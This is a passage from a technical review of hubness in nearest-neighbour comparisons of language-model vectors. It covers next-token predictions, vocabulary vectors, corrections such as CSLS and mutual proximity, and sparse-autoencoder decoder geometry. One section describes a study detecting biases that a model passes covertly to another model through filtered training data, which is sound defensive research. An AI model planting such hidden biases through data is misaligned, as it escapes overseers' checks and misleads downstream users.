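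Even so, the hubness was extreme. Skewness ranged from 41 to 90 across the models and text collections, and each combination had about 500 hubs. The largest hub in each was among the ten most likely tokens for more than 11,000 of the 50,000 contexts. For Pythia on Pile10k, 540 hub tokens filled about 65% of all top-ten places, calculated by multiplying the number of hubs by their average k-occurrence.

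These hubs were the most common tokens in English text, such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break. Hubs that were more frequent in the text collection tended to have a higher k-occurrence, with a rank correlation of at least 0.63 for every model. The hubs also depended on the kind of text. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71 with token frequencies from Pile10k but only 0.25 with frequencies from Bookcorpus.

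Hubs don't seem to harm prediction. When Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% when it was not. Hub predictions were more accurate in all 15 combinations of model and text collection, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Common words may simply be easier to predict, so this doesn't show that being a hub makes a prediction more accurate. But it does rule out the idea that these tokens are on the lists by mistake.

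The same results show how much skewness depends on the number of candidates. On Pile10k, skewness was 42 for Mistral (about 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary), 50 to 53 for Pythia, OLMo and OPT (about 50,000), and 87 for Llama (about 128,000). It is nearly proportional to the square root of vocabulary size. This would be expected if a similar few hundred tokens filled the lists in every model and a larger vocabulary mainly added tokens that hardly ever appear. Llama's predictions may therefore be no more concentrated than Mistral's. Similarly, matching one SAE's features to those of a wider SAE could raise the skewness just by adding candidates that match nothing.

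### Contexts and vocabulary vectors

Nielsen and colleagues then made two comparisons that a researcher might make but that are not part of the models' computation. In one, they compared the contexts with each other, using each model's last-layer vector for the final token. By Euclidean distance, Pythia had 404 hubs among the 50,000 Pile10k contexts, and the largest appeared in 887 nearest-neighbor lists. By cosine, it had 156 hubs, and the largest appeared in 455 lists. All five models had hubs by either measure on all three text collections, though OLMo and Llama had fewer than the others.

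(Their results list a skewness of 70.69 for Mistral's contexts under cosine on all three collections. This must be an error, because skewness can't exceed the largest deviation from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is below 60 here. The number is exactly what results when ten contexts fill every list, as happened when the researchers compared Mistral's contexts by softmax.)

Nielsen and colleagues read some of the lists and judged that the hubs had little to do with the contexts around them. In Pythia, for example, a fragment of a citation about packing boxes was among the ten nearest neighbours of a passage about a photograph taken in Bahia and of another about an eviction. This evidence is informal and may understate how related the hubs are to those contexts. The model uses a final-token vector to predict what comes next, so contexts can be similar in ways unrelated to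 their topics. For example, another passage with the same hub as a neighbour also breaks off in the middle of a citation.

The case is clearer for the vocabulary vectors, which the researchers compared with each other in the same way.

| Model | Largest k-occurrence, distance | Largest k-occurrence, cosine | Skewness, distance | Skewness, cosine | Hubs, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 7,010 | 480 | 28 | 16 | 213 |
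| OLMo | 16,758 | 153 | 48 | 2.9 | 2 |
| OPT | 49,567 | 17,868 | 134 | 188 | 131 |
| Mistral | 15,492 | 5,908 | 56 | 48 | 42 |
| Llama | 75,630 | 9,633 | 120 | 52 | 157 |

When neighbours were ranked by distance, one token in OPT was a neighbour of almost the entire vocabulary. The top hubs were mostly junk: Pythia's were long runs of spaces after a line break, OPT's included a padding symbol and a made-up placeholder word, and several of Llama's were scraps of code punctuation. The hubs' k-occurrences had no clear positive correlation with token frequency. Most of Pythia's hubs never occurred in Pile10k, so readers are unlikely to accept them as the closest matches for thousands of ordinary words.

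OLMo is the exception. Its top hubs by distance were recognisable word fragments such as "glimp" and "supernat", and by cosine it had only two hubs, the larger of which appeared in 153 lists. Its skewness of 2.9 is far below that of the other models, though still about nine times the chance value. Nielsen and colleagues don't explain why OLMo differs.

The vocabulary results also show that a set of vectors can have hubs even when its distances are well spread out. In Pythia and OPT, there was a gap between zero and the smallest distance between two vocabulary vectors, which the researchers took as a sign of distance concentration. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama, the distances extended down to zero, yet junk hubs still appeared in Mistral and Llama.

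The OPT results show another way skewness can mislead. Switching from distance to cosine cut OPT's largest k-occurrence by almost two-thirds, but the skewness rose from 134 to 188. Skewness measures deviations relative to their overall spread, and the other hubs shrank even more than the largest one, which left the largest more extreme relative to that spread.

### Harmless and spurious hubs

A hub is a neighbour of many points. It is harmless if it is related to them in the way that matters for the comparison, and spurious (Nielsen and colleagues say "nuisance hub") if it is not. Whether a hub is harmless or spurious depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. The word "the" is a sensible guess for the next word in thousands of contexts, but a poor choice for the word closest in meaning to "glacier".

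The skewness score cannot distinguish the two kinds. Pythia's next-token predictions on Bookcorpus had a skewness of about 55 after 512 training steps and about 53 after all 143,000. Over the same period, the correlation between the hubs' k-occurrences and token frequency rose from 0.39 to 0.72. Training changed which tokens were hubs, and made them more sensible, but had little effect on the amount of hubness.

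Radovanović and colleagues had already found something similar in labelled data sets. They called a point's appearance in another point's neighbour list "bad" if the two points had different labels. Across their 50 data sets, the proportion of bad appearances had a rank correlation of only −0.08 with skewness. For example, two of the sets both have two classes, a skewness of about 2 and an intrinsic dimension between 149 and 191, but 4.5% of appearances were bad in the set of handwritten digits, compared with 31% in the set of texts from a web directory.

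Bad appearances correlated at 0.85 with how often points with different labels fell into the same cluster. Higher intrinsic dimension mainly concentrated more of the bad appearances on the hubs. A data set with strong hubness therefore need not have more wrong neighbours overall, but a single hub may account for many of them.

Controlling for hubness does not always overturn a conclusion. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2026) examines methods that detect changes in a word's meaning by comparing its uses in old and modern texts. An old use that happened to look modern could become the nearest neighbour of many modern ones and hide a real change. To test for this, the researchers matched old and modern uses one to one, so that no use could serve as a neighbour twice. They concluded that hubness did not explain how well the nearest-neighbour methods worked.

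A high hubness score is thus a reason to inspect the hubs before judging whether their matches are valid. For each large hub, one can sample the points that have it as a neighbour and check whether the claimed relation holds, preferably using evidence other than the similarity that produced the list. Radovanović and colleagues used labels for this. For an SAE, one could use the inputs on which the two features fire. Some hubs may well pass this check. If a broad feature in a small dictionary has split into many narrower ones in a larger dictionary, it should be their closest match.

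### From vocabulary vectors to decoder directions

The unembedding matrix is the most like an SAE's dictionary of everything measured so far. It contains tens of thousands of learned vectors in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and the model uses them through dot products. Comparing them by cosine similarity ignores their lengths, as it does for decoder directions. Four of the five models had dozens of hubs or more when the vectors were compared by cosine similarity.

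In Pythia's saved training checkpoints, hubs first appeared between steps 16,000 and 64,000. Under cosine similarity, the skewness among its vocabulary vectors was 0.39 after 512 steps, close to chance, and about 1.1 after 4,000 and 16,000 steps, still with no hubs. It had reached 8.4, with 8 hubs, by 64,000 steps and was 15.6, with 213 hubs, at the end of training. Vectors with nearly random directions had developed strong hubs during training, so a dictionary that starts from random directions could too.

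There are also reasons to expect less hubness in a dictionary. An SAE has a separate constant vector, b, that can represent whatever all activations have in common, so its features are less likely to share a common direction. Sparsity also discourages duplicate features. Hubs are still possible, because a family of related features can share a direction that b does not cover, and absorption can tilt one feature towards another. Even matrices with the same role can differ greatly in hubness, as OLMo's vocabulary vectors, with just two hubs, illustrate.

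Dead features, which never fire, may be a counterpart to junk tokens. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that a dead feature still has a decoder direction and affects geometric measurements of the dictionary, although it has no effect on what the language model computes. Dead features can appear in neighbour lists unless researchers remove them. Their directions after training determine whether they become hubs, antihubs or neither.

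Counting k-occurrences would determine how much hubness a given dictionary has, and it would take little compute. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* analyses 40 released dictionaries from five families of models, using only their decoder directions and comparing each dictionary with a control of the same shape. It measures geometric properties other than k-occurrences, and its calculations took seconds per dictionary. Counting k-occurrences would need no more data.

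## Corrections for hubness: how they work and how they did in trials

A researcher who finds hubs by counting k-occurrences can inspect them one by one or replace cosine similarity with a score that penalises them. Such scores come from fields like music recommendation, translation and image search, where the same few songs, words or pictures kept appearing in the results. The scores adjust a pair's similarity according to how similar its two members are to other points.

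### Centring

Centring subtracts the mean m of all the vectors from every vector before comparing them. Feldbauer and Flexer (2018), in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces*, take the dot product of the centred vectors, which expands to

(x − m) · (y − m) = x·y − x·m − y·m + |m|²

For vectors of length one, x·m is the average cosine of x, so centring subtracts both members' average cosines from a pair's cosine and adds a constant. One can also rescale the centred vectors to length one and compare them by cosine, as in the earlier example with a common direction.

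Centring a dictionary of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions takes about 38 million subtractions, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. But centring corrects only for a centre that the whole set shares, so it can miss hubs near the centres of separate clusters.

### Local scaling

Zelnik-Manor and Perona (2004), in *Self-Tuning Spectral Clustering*, were trying to cluster data in which some groups are tight and others loose, so that no single distance counts as "close" everywhere. Their solution was to give each point its own scale. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, later used the same formula against hubs:

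LS(x, y) = 1 − exp(−d(x, y)² / (σ_x σ_y))

Here d(x, y) is the ordinary distance, and σ_x is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. The corrected distance lies between 0 and 1. A hub has many points close by, so its σ is small and its corrected distances are large. An isolated point has a large σ, which brings its neighbours closer. A variant called NICDM divides d(x, y) by the square root of μ_x μ_y, where μ_x is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours.

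Most of the computation goes into the distances, whose number grows with the square of the dictionary's width. The method also relies on the distance to the k-th neighbour being a fair measure of how crowded a point's surroundings are, and the user has to choose k.

### Mutual proximity

Schnitzer and colleagues also introduced mutual proximity, which uses a point's distances to all the others and not just to the nearest few. In a set of n points,

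MP(x, y) = (number of points j with d(x, j) > d(x, y) and d(y, j) > d(x, y)) / (n − 2)

Mutual proximity scores a pair of points by the share of other points that are farther from both members of the pair than the members are from each other. If a hub is the nearest neighbour of x, but 200 other points are closer to the hub than x is, none of those 200 counts towards the pair's score. Another point that has x among its own nearest neighbours can then score higher with x than the hub does. The hub remains a top-ranked neighbour only for the few points nearest to it.

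The exact count is expensive, because it goes through every other point for every pair. For 16,384 directions that means about two trillion checks, and doubling the width multiplies the number by eight. The Gaussian form is much cheaper. It treats the distances from each point as draws from a normal distribution and the distances from x and from y as independent:

MP(x, y) ≈ P(X > d(x, y)) × P(Y > d(x, y))

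X and Y are normal variables with the mean and standard deviation of the distances from x and from y, respectively. Each point needs only those two numbers, which reduces the computation to that needed for the distances themselves. For very wide dictionaries, Feldbauer and colleagues offer approximate versions of mutual proximity and local scaling in scikit-hubness, for which the computation grows linearly with the number of points.

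The Gaussian form may fit most of the distances well but be wrong about the nearest neighbours, which lie at the extreme end, and this would matter for dictionaries. Rounding can also erase differences between scores. If the cosines were spread as in the random-direction baseline for 2,304 dimensions, double-precision arithmetic would round the score of every pair with a cosine above about 0.17 to exactly 1, so a pair at 0.4 and a pair at 0.7 would tie. Working with logarithms of the small tail probabilities avoids this.

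### CSLS

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, devised cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) for matching words between two languages, a task with the same form as matching features between two dictionaries. The score is

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

where r(x) is the average cosine between x and its k nearest neighbours in the other set, and r(y) is the average cosine between y and its k nearest neighbours in the set that x comes from. Within a single dictionary, both averages come from the same set. To compute the score, one searches for neighbours once in each direction, stores one average per vector and subtracts.

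*Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that, for a given x, r(x) is the same for every candidate y. Only r(y) can change the order given by cosine similarity, so ranking by CSLS is the same as ranking by cos(x, y) − r(y)/2. The r(x) term matters only when comparing scores across different features x, for instance to decide which of a thousand best matches are the most reliable.

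Because of the factor of one half, CSLS only partly corrects for hubness. If a hub's cosine with every other feature is 0.02 too high, r for the hub is also 0.02 too high, and CSLS removes only 0.01 of the advantage. In the earlier example with a common direction, CSLS with k = 10 would cut the number of features that have the special feature as their nearest neighbour from about 21 to about five, whereas centring cut it to 0.7.

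In *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the strength of the penalty adjustable. They rank images for a caption by cosine − α r(y), where r(y) is computed from a reference collection of captions. Setting α = ½ gives the same ranking as CSLS with that collection. They tune α and k on examples with known answers. The penalties don't depend on the query, so one can compute them in advance.

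CSLS penalises a feature for having many close neighbours, on the assumption that they result from its position rather than from real relationships. A parent feature with ten genuine children violates this assumption but receives the same penalty as a spurious hub.

### Five features worked through

A small invented example illustrates the differences. Features A, B, C and D each have a cosine of 0.30 with a fifth feature, H. The cosine between A and B is 0.28, as is the cosine between C and D, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0.05. By cosine, H is the nearest neighbour of all four, though A and B, and C and D, look like natural pairs.

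For CSLS with k = 3, the three nearest neighbours of A have cosines of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.05, so r(A) = 0.21. By symmetry, r(B) is also 0.21. All of H's neighbours have a cosine of 0.30, so r(H) = 0.30. Then

CSLS(A, H) = 0.60 − 0.21 − 0.30 = 0.09

CSLS(A, B) = 0.56 − 0.21 − 0.21 = 0.14

Mutual proximity scores a pair by the fraction of the other three features that are farther from both members than the members are from each other. B, C and D are all farther from A than H is, but they tie with A in distance from H, and a tie doesn't count as farther, so the score for A and H is 0. For A and B, C and D count but H is closer to both, so the score is 2/3.

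| Pair | Cosine | Cosine after centring | Local scaling, k = 3 (lower is closer) | Mutual proximity | CSLS, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.53 | 2/3 | 0.14 |
| A and H | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.09 |
| A and C | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.63 | 0 | −0.32 |

All four corrections make B the nearest neighbour of A. (The centred cosines are negative because each vector makes up a fifth of the mean, a distortion that would vanish in a large dictionary.)

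The correction is less robust than the table suggests. With k = 2 instead of 3, CSLS gives 0.01 for A and H and −0.02 for A and B, so H stays on top. B overtakes H only if r(H) exceeds r(B) by more than 0.04, twice the gap between their cosines with A. With k = 2, r(B) is the average of 0.30 and 0.28, which is almost as high as r(H). For the correction to work, k must be large enough to include neighbours beyond a feature's close relatives. In *SATTC*, a paper on using brain recordings to identify the image a person was looking at, Huang and Zhu (2026) object on similar grounds to using one k for every point, which they argue can penalise true hubs too little and rare but correct neighbours too much.

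The mutual proximity result depends on the exact ties. If H were slightly closer to D than to A, B and C, those three would each be farther from both D and H than D and H are from each other. The score for D and H would jump from 0 to 1, and H would remain D's nearest neighbour. The CSLS scores would barely change, and CSLS would still pair D with C.

### Trials on labelled data

The broadest comparison is by Feldbauer and Flexer, who tested twelve methods on 50 data sets, many of which they chose for their strong hubness. They tuned each method's settings to minimise hubness on part of the data, then predicted the class labels of held-out items from those of their nearest neighbours. A good correction should reduce the skewness of the 10-occurrences and make these predictions more accurate.

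Local scaling, NICDM and mutual proximity cut hubness substantially and were significantly more accurate than Euclidean distance, but only local scaling was also significantly more accurate than plain cosine. The benefits appeared in data sets with a skewness above about 1.2 to 1.4. Below that, there was little hubness to correct, and the methods did no noticeable harm. The Gaussian form of mutual proximity was not significantly worse than the exact one. Centring helped mainly with text, and Feldbauer and Flexer suggest that it failed elsewhere because real data have several centres.

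Other methods reduced hubness without improving the neighbours. Two of them, which score a pair by how many nearest neighbours its members share, reduced hubness about as much as mutual proximity did but predicted less accurately than plain cosine. Conversely, a localised form of centring greatly increased the skewness for a set of Amazon reviews and still improved accuracy.

The proportion of neighbour relations that are mutual was a better guide to accuracy. It averaged 50% before correction and 73 to 75% after mutual proximity, local scaling or NICDM. Feldbauer and Flexer's ranking of the methods by this proportion had a correlation of 0.72 with their ranking by accuracy.

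Nielsen and Hansen tested corrections on embeddings of whole texts. Their best method combined mutual proximity with a step they call f-norm, which replaces the values in each dimension with draws from a normal distribution, arranged in the same order, and rescales each vector to length one. They used four pretrained models to sort messages from 20 internet newsgroups by topic. Skewness fell from 6.6–11.5 to about 2, and error rates fell from 29.5–32.4% to 27.2–30.0%. On two other text collections, where skewness started at only about 2, error rates hardly changed.

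On the newsgroup messages, mutual proximity alone improved the Robin Hood index but increased the skewness, in one model from 8.8 to 21.0. The cause was a group of 268 messages that were empty or contained only spaces. Ten of them had a k-occurrence above 100 before the correction, and ten still did afterwards. Since k was also 10, it is likely that these messages had identical vectors and the search kept listing the same ten. Exact duplicates in a dictionary could produce the same kind of hubs, so merging them before applying a correction would be sensible.

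### Trials with known matches

The trials of CSLS are closer to the problem of matching the dictionaries of two sparse autoencoders. Conneau and colleagues took vectors for 200,000 words in each language and used 5,000 known translations to learn a rotation from one language's space to the other's. They looked up 1,500 words and checked whether the top match was a correct translation. CSLS beat plain cosine in all twelve directions they tested, by 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points. The largest gain was for English to Esperanto, where accuracy rose from 22.1% to 29.3%. In a second task, finding a sentence's translation among 200,000 sentences, CSLS raised accuracy from 53.5% to 69.5% for Italian to English and from 42.6% to 66.1% for English to Italian. Results were essentially the same with k = 5, 10 and 50.

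*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that CSLS with k = 10 finds the correct translation more often than cosine does when applied to vectors from multilingual language models.

*MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues, 2026) tested CSLS on image search. Each query was a caption naming one small object in a cluttered photograph, and the system had to find that photograph among 3,248. With k = 10, CSLS ranked the right photograph first for 50.3% of captions, up from 47.1% without it. The skewness fell from 2.35 to 1.80, and the share of photographs that never appeared in any result list fell from 1.6% to 0.4%. Performance was about the same for k = 5, 10 and 20, and about one point lower for k = 1.

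Choosing among four of the corrections mattered less than applying one. In a test on held-out captions with a modified similarity score, accuracy was 48.7% without correction and between 50.7% and 51.5% with CSLS and three alternatives, including nearest neighbor normalization. On a second collection, CSLS came last of the four, but all of them raised accuracy by about three points or more. Accuracy collapsed with another method, QBNorm, at its default setting because its formula is designed for a wider range of similarities than these models produce. Default settings could also fail on decoder directions, since most of them may be nearly perpendicular.

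### Where correction failed or backfired

CSLS did worse than cosine in *ADELT* (2023), a paper on translating code between the deep-learning libraries Keras and PyTorch. The system matches function and parameter names across the two libraries. From Keras to PyTorch, replacing cosine with CSLS barely changed how often the top match was right (90.0% against 89.6%), but the quality of the translated code fell from 82.0 to 76.2 on a 100-point scale. The paper attributes this to the vocabularies being too small for hubness to be a problem, while a penalty based on the nearest few neighbours can hurt when there are few valid candidates.

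Corrections can also do little for models that have already been fine-tuned. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction raised the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image-text model, from 30.4% to 37.5% on one collection of captions. The image with the most matches was the top result for 162 captions before the correction and 48 after. But for a larger model that had already been fine-tuned on the collection used to test it, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.8%.

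Peter and colleagues found that the benefit can depend on the length of the neighbour list. They compared the neighbours of their 150 piano-performance words with groupings by professional musicians, and applied mutual proximity with a neighbourhood size of eight, about the size of the groups. Lists of around eight neighbours agreed with the musicians about 20% better than before, but shorter lists agreed less well. The decline may be partly noise, since the musicians did not rank the words within a group. Still, a correction that improves a list of ten may not improve the single best match, which most claims about matching features use.

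### Hub centring in the search for hidden biases

One recent use comes from AI safety. A language model with a bias, such as one in favor of the United Kingdom, can pass it on to another model through training data, even after filtering removes every explicit mention of it. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tried to identify the topic of such a bias from the text alone. They computed an embedding for each answer in the data, subtracted the embeddings of unbiased models' answers to the same prompts, and averaged the results into a signature for the data set. Then they looked for the 20 words whose embeddings were closest to the signature.

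Some words were close to the signatures of many data sets, whatever the bias. To correct for this, Jürß and Liò subtracted each word's average similarity to a group of reference data sets, a step they call hub centring:

corrected similarity(D, w) = cos(D, w) − average of cos(D′, w) over the reference data sets D′

If all the vectors have length one, this is the same as subtracting the mean reference signature from the signature of D and then taking the dot product with w, so it centres only one side of the comparison.

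The researchers scored hub centring by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect identification and 0 for chance. When they had an unbiased copy of the model that wrote the data, hub centring raised the score from 0.52 to 0.83, increasing correct detections from 90% to 97% and cutting false alarms from 26% to 7%. But when they did not know which model had written the data, it lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.37. False alarms fell from 11% to 2%, but correct detections also fell, from 57% to 25%.

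In the second setting, Jürß and Liò deliberately assumed a worst case. The reference group included data sets with the same bias, so subtracting their average removed some of the signal. The group included no data sets from the unknown model, so the model's style remained. In a dictionary, a correction could likewise remove part of the relationship the researcher is looking for if the features that set the penalty include many that are truly related to the feature in question.

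### What the trials leave open for dictionaries

The researchers in these trials could check their results against class labels, known translations or the photograph that a caption described. Nobody has a list of which features in two SAEs of a language model correspond, so a researcher can see that a correction changed the neighbours but not whether it improved them. A drop in skewness doesn't show that they improved, since some methods in Feldbauer and Flexer's trial reduced hubness and made the neighbours worse. The proportion of mutual neighbours may be a better sign, but the evidence linking it to accuracy comes from other kinds of data.

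The matching problem also differs. Almost every word in a translation test has a correct answer among the candidates, so moving a hub out of first place can put the correct answer there. But a feature in a wide dictionary may have no counterpart in a narrower one, in which case removing a hub from the top of its list only promotes another wrong answer. The work on lexical gaps comes closest to this situation, because it includes words with no translation in the other language and uses the CSLS score of the nearest word as a graded measure of match quality.

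The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Feldbauer and Flexer saw improvements above a skewness of about 1.2 to 1.4, while Nielsen and Hansen saw consistent improvements only above about 3. Without k-occurrence counts for trained dictionaries, we can't tell whether their skewness exceeds either threshold.

### The loss of an absolute scale

A cosine of 0.7 is the same angle in any dictionary, but a corrected score depends on which other features are present. In a dictionary of 16,384 directions and 2,304 dimensions, two features with a cosine of 0.7 and no other close neighbours have a CSLS score of about 1.1 with k = 10. If they belong instead to a family of eleven features that all have a cosine of 0.7 with each other, r is 0.7 for both and their score is exactly 0. Two unrelated features that are neighbours at a cosine of 0.08 score about 0.01, slightly more than the members of the family.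 For each member of the family, CSLS still ranks the other members first, but no single cut-off can separate related pairs from unrelated ones here.

Mutual proximity measures rank, although its range of 0 to 1 makes it look more like a fixed scale. Two features that are each other's nearest neighbours get a score of 1 whether their cosine is 0.08 or 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would be far too lenient, because about one pair in six would pass it in a dictionary of random directions, including pairs with a cosine of only 0.02.

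So a researcher can't replace cosine with a corrected score and keep the rule that 0.7 means "the same feature". Adding features to the dictionary could also change a pair's score even if the pair's directions stayed the same, which would make it harder to compare dictionaries of different widths. A researcher could instead choose each feature's match by the corrected score, then apply the threshold to the raw cosine of the chosen pair. Conneau and colleagues did something similar to judge their translations without a bilingual dictionary. They used CSLS to pick a translation for each of the 10,000 most frequent words, then measured quality by the average raw cosine of the chosen pairs.

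## Measurements of trained dictionaries: neighbours, density and clusters

Whether a dictionary needs any of these corrections depends on how training has arranged its decoder directions. Hubs can form when some directions align with a common direction more than others do, and many features have no close neighbour that would rank above a hub. Researchers have partly measured both conditions, usually while studying something else.

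### How close the nearest neighbours are

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, looked at nearest neighbours in real dictionaries because they were worried about wasted features. Some properties of a text may vary continuously and trace out a curved surface in activation space. An SAE could keep lowering its loss by using more and more features to cover such a surface instead of learning rarer properties. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million properties for this reason. Features that cover the same surface would have very similar decoder directions, so they would be close neighbours.

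In several Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the features' highest cosines to any other feature in the same dictionary were well above those of random directions. Random directions would give about 0.09 for a dictionary of 262,144 features in 2,304 dimensions. But only a small fraction of the features had an extremely close neighbour.

In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, an angle of less than 15 degrees. Michaud and colleagues examined these features in one SAE with about 262,000 features and found that all the neighbours were dead, meaning that they did not fire on any of more than 250 million tokens. The features that did fire often responded to single digits or single letters. The researchers wonder whether training began to cover a surface with several features and one died when two came too close, but they are not confident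 in any explanation.

A dead near-copy that is close to only one living feature is not a hub, but it ranks first in that feature's neighbour list. A researcher who forgets to remove dead features would therefore learn nothing from the top match.

The rest of the distribution limits where hubs could form. A weak hub, like the one in the earlier example with a common direction, can dominate the neighbour lists only of features whose nearest neighbour is barely closer than chance.

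Close neighbours were more common in an SAE that Michaud and colleagues trained on the image classifier Inception-v1, where a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 features had a neighbour at a very high cosine similarity. These may be duplicates, since the SAE's penalty depended on the sum of the activations, which stays the same when one feature's activation is split between two identical features.

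A histogram of all pairs is less informative than one of nearest neighbours. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the cosines between features of standard SAEs for vision models peak sharply at zero. They spread more widely in a design that picks features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. But a dictionary with hubs can also have a sharp peak at zero. In the earlier example, the cosines of ordinary pairs average 0.01, and only one pair in 8,192 includes the special feature, so that feature barely affects the histogram.

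### Uneven directions

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, measured how unevenly decoder directions are spread in GPT-2. Their paper is about attention heads, but they needed a realistic degree of unevenness for one of their tests and used SAE dictionaries to estimate it. They took a public dictionary for each of the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2, with 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions. They define their measure with a matrix, but for dictionaries as uneven as these it reduces to

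unevenness = d × (average squared cosine of the features with v) − 1

where d is the number of dimensions and v is the direction that makes the average largest. In a perfectly even dictionary, the average squared cosine with every direction is 1/d, so the unevenness is zero. A random dictionary of this size would score about 0.4, because some direction always comes out ahead by chance. The GPT-2 dictionaries scored between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. (The appendix labels these numbers as the norm of an unscaled matrix, but that norm can't be below 32, the number of directions per dimension.)

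Solving for the average squared cosine between the features and v gives 0.014 to 0.073. If every feature had the same absolute cosine with v, that value would be 0.12 to 0.27, compared with a typical 0.036 for random directions.

This is at least comparable to the earlier example, where ordinary features had a cosine of 0.1 with the common direction. That direction adds 0.01 to the cosine between two such features, about half a standard deviation of a random cosine in 2,304 dimensions. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, it adds between 0.4 and 2.0 standard deviations.

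Squaring the cosines removes their sign, so the measure can't distinguish a dictionary whose features all lean the same way along v from one in which half lean each way. Averaging hides how the features differ. A value of 0.073 could mean that nearly every feature has a cosine of about 0.27 with v, in which case a feature with a much larger cosine would become a hub. It could also mean that about 1,800 features point exactly along v and the rest are perpendicular to it, in which case those 1,800 would be each other's neighbours and the rest would be unaffected.

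*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) also found that SAE features are spread unevenly. In the dictionaries it studied, the variances along the principal components fall off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers, so the layer matters when choosing a dictionary to check for hubs.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* tests whether this unevenness comes from the language model or from SAE training. Of the 40 matrices in that study, 24 are SAE decoders and 16 are weight matrices from a language model. The measure is leverage, defined for feature i as

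h_i = d_i · (S⁻¹ d_i)

where S is the sum of the matrices d_j d_jᵀ over all features j. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a leverage of 1, and overlap with other features lowers it. The leverages always add up to the number of dimensions, so only their spread can vary. In random dictionaries of the same shapes, their standard deviation was 0.5% to 2% of the mean. In the 40 trained matrices, it was 9% to 47%.

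Evidence about the cause comes from two sets of SAEs from the research group EleutherAI, trained with the same recipe and data. One set was for the small language model SmolLM2-135M and the other for a copy of that model with random weights. The SAEs for the random copy had a spread of only 6% to 8%, and by the study's main measure they were more even than their counterparts in all ten layers. Most of the unevenness therefore seems to reflect what the language model learned, although only one model was tested this way.

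In dictionaries for one layer of Pythia-160M, the spread also rose with width, from 28% of the mean at 5 directions per dimension to 47% at 85.

However, leverage is a poor detector of hubs. In the earlier example, the special feature's leverage would be only 8% below average, and one such value among 16,384 would hardly change the spread. The study also gives an opposite case, in which stacking several copies of the same set of perpendicular directions makes every leverage exactly equal, even though every feature has exact duplicates.

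### The component that dominates the activations

Delisle and Tan identify a specific direction that many features could share. Language models often produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These tokens attract attention largely regardless of the text's content. Because these values are so large, most of the variance in a middle layer's activations lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

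The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, with 64 active features per token and four times as many features as dimensions. They trained at least two SAEs per model from different random starting points and checked which features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also ranked features by importance, meaning how much worse the model predicted text when they removed that feature from the reconstruction.

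One would expect the most important features to reappear most reliably. In five of the models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important features did, compared with 47% to 63% of all features. (Using each counterpart at most once hardly changed the result for important features.)

Delisle and Tan's explanation uses a feature's alignment, which is the squared cosine between its decoder direction and PC1. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recurred at the usual rate. Each dictionary also had 38 to 106 features with intermediate alignments, which the researchers call tiles because together they cover PC1. The intermediate range started at 0.01 in three models and 0.03 in the other seven. At most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. Five of the ten dictionaries also had one or two features with an alignment of at least 0.6, and these recurred in every run.

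Tiles don't recur because there are many ways to build the same vector. Let v be PC1, let u be any direction perpendicular to it, and take two features

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both features fire equally, their u parts cancel and the sum points exactly along v. Another run can do the same with a direction u′ perpendicular to both u and v. Each of its features then has a cosine of cos²θ with each of the first run's, which can be arbitrarily small. TopK limits how many features fire, not how strongly, so it does not penalise the larger activations this arrangement needs.

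PC1's contribution to the cosine between two features is the product of their cosines with PC1. In terms of their alignments a₁ and a₂, which are the squares of those cosines, the contribution is √(a₁a₂) if the cosines have the same sign and −√(a₁a₂) if they have opposite signs.

| Alignments of the two features | Cosine from PC1 alone |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.03 |
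| 0.03 and 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 |

At the low end, PC1 contributes about as much as chance does. In GPT-2, about 17 of the roughly 65 tiles could have reached an alignment of 0.01 by chance.

Tiles in the same dictionary may be even less similar than the table suggests, because their components outside PC1 have to cancel. Suppose 63 tiles, each with alignment a, fire equally strongly and cancel exactly outside PC1. Their components perpendicular to PC1 then have an average dot product of −(1 − a)/62, or about −0.016. This lowers the average cosine between tiles from 0.03 to 0.014 when a is 0.03, and makes it slightly negative when a is 0.01. About 63 of the 64 active features on a massive-activation token in GPT-2 have an alignment of at least 0.01, so 63 is a realistic number of tiles.

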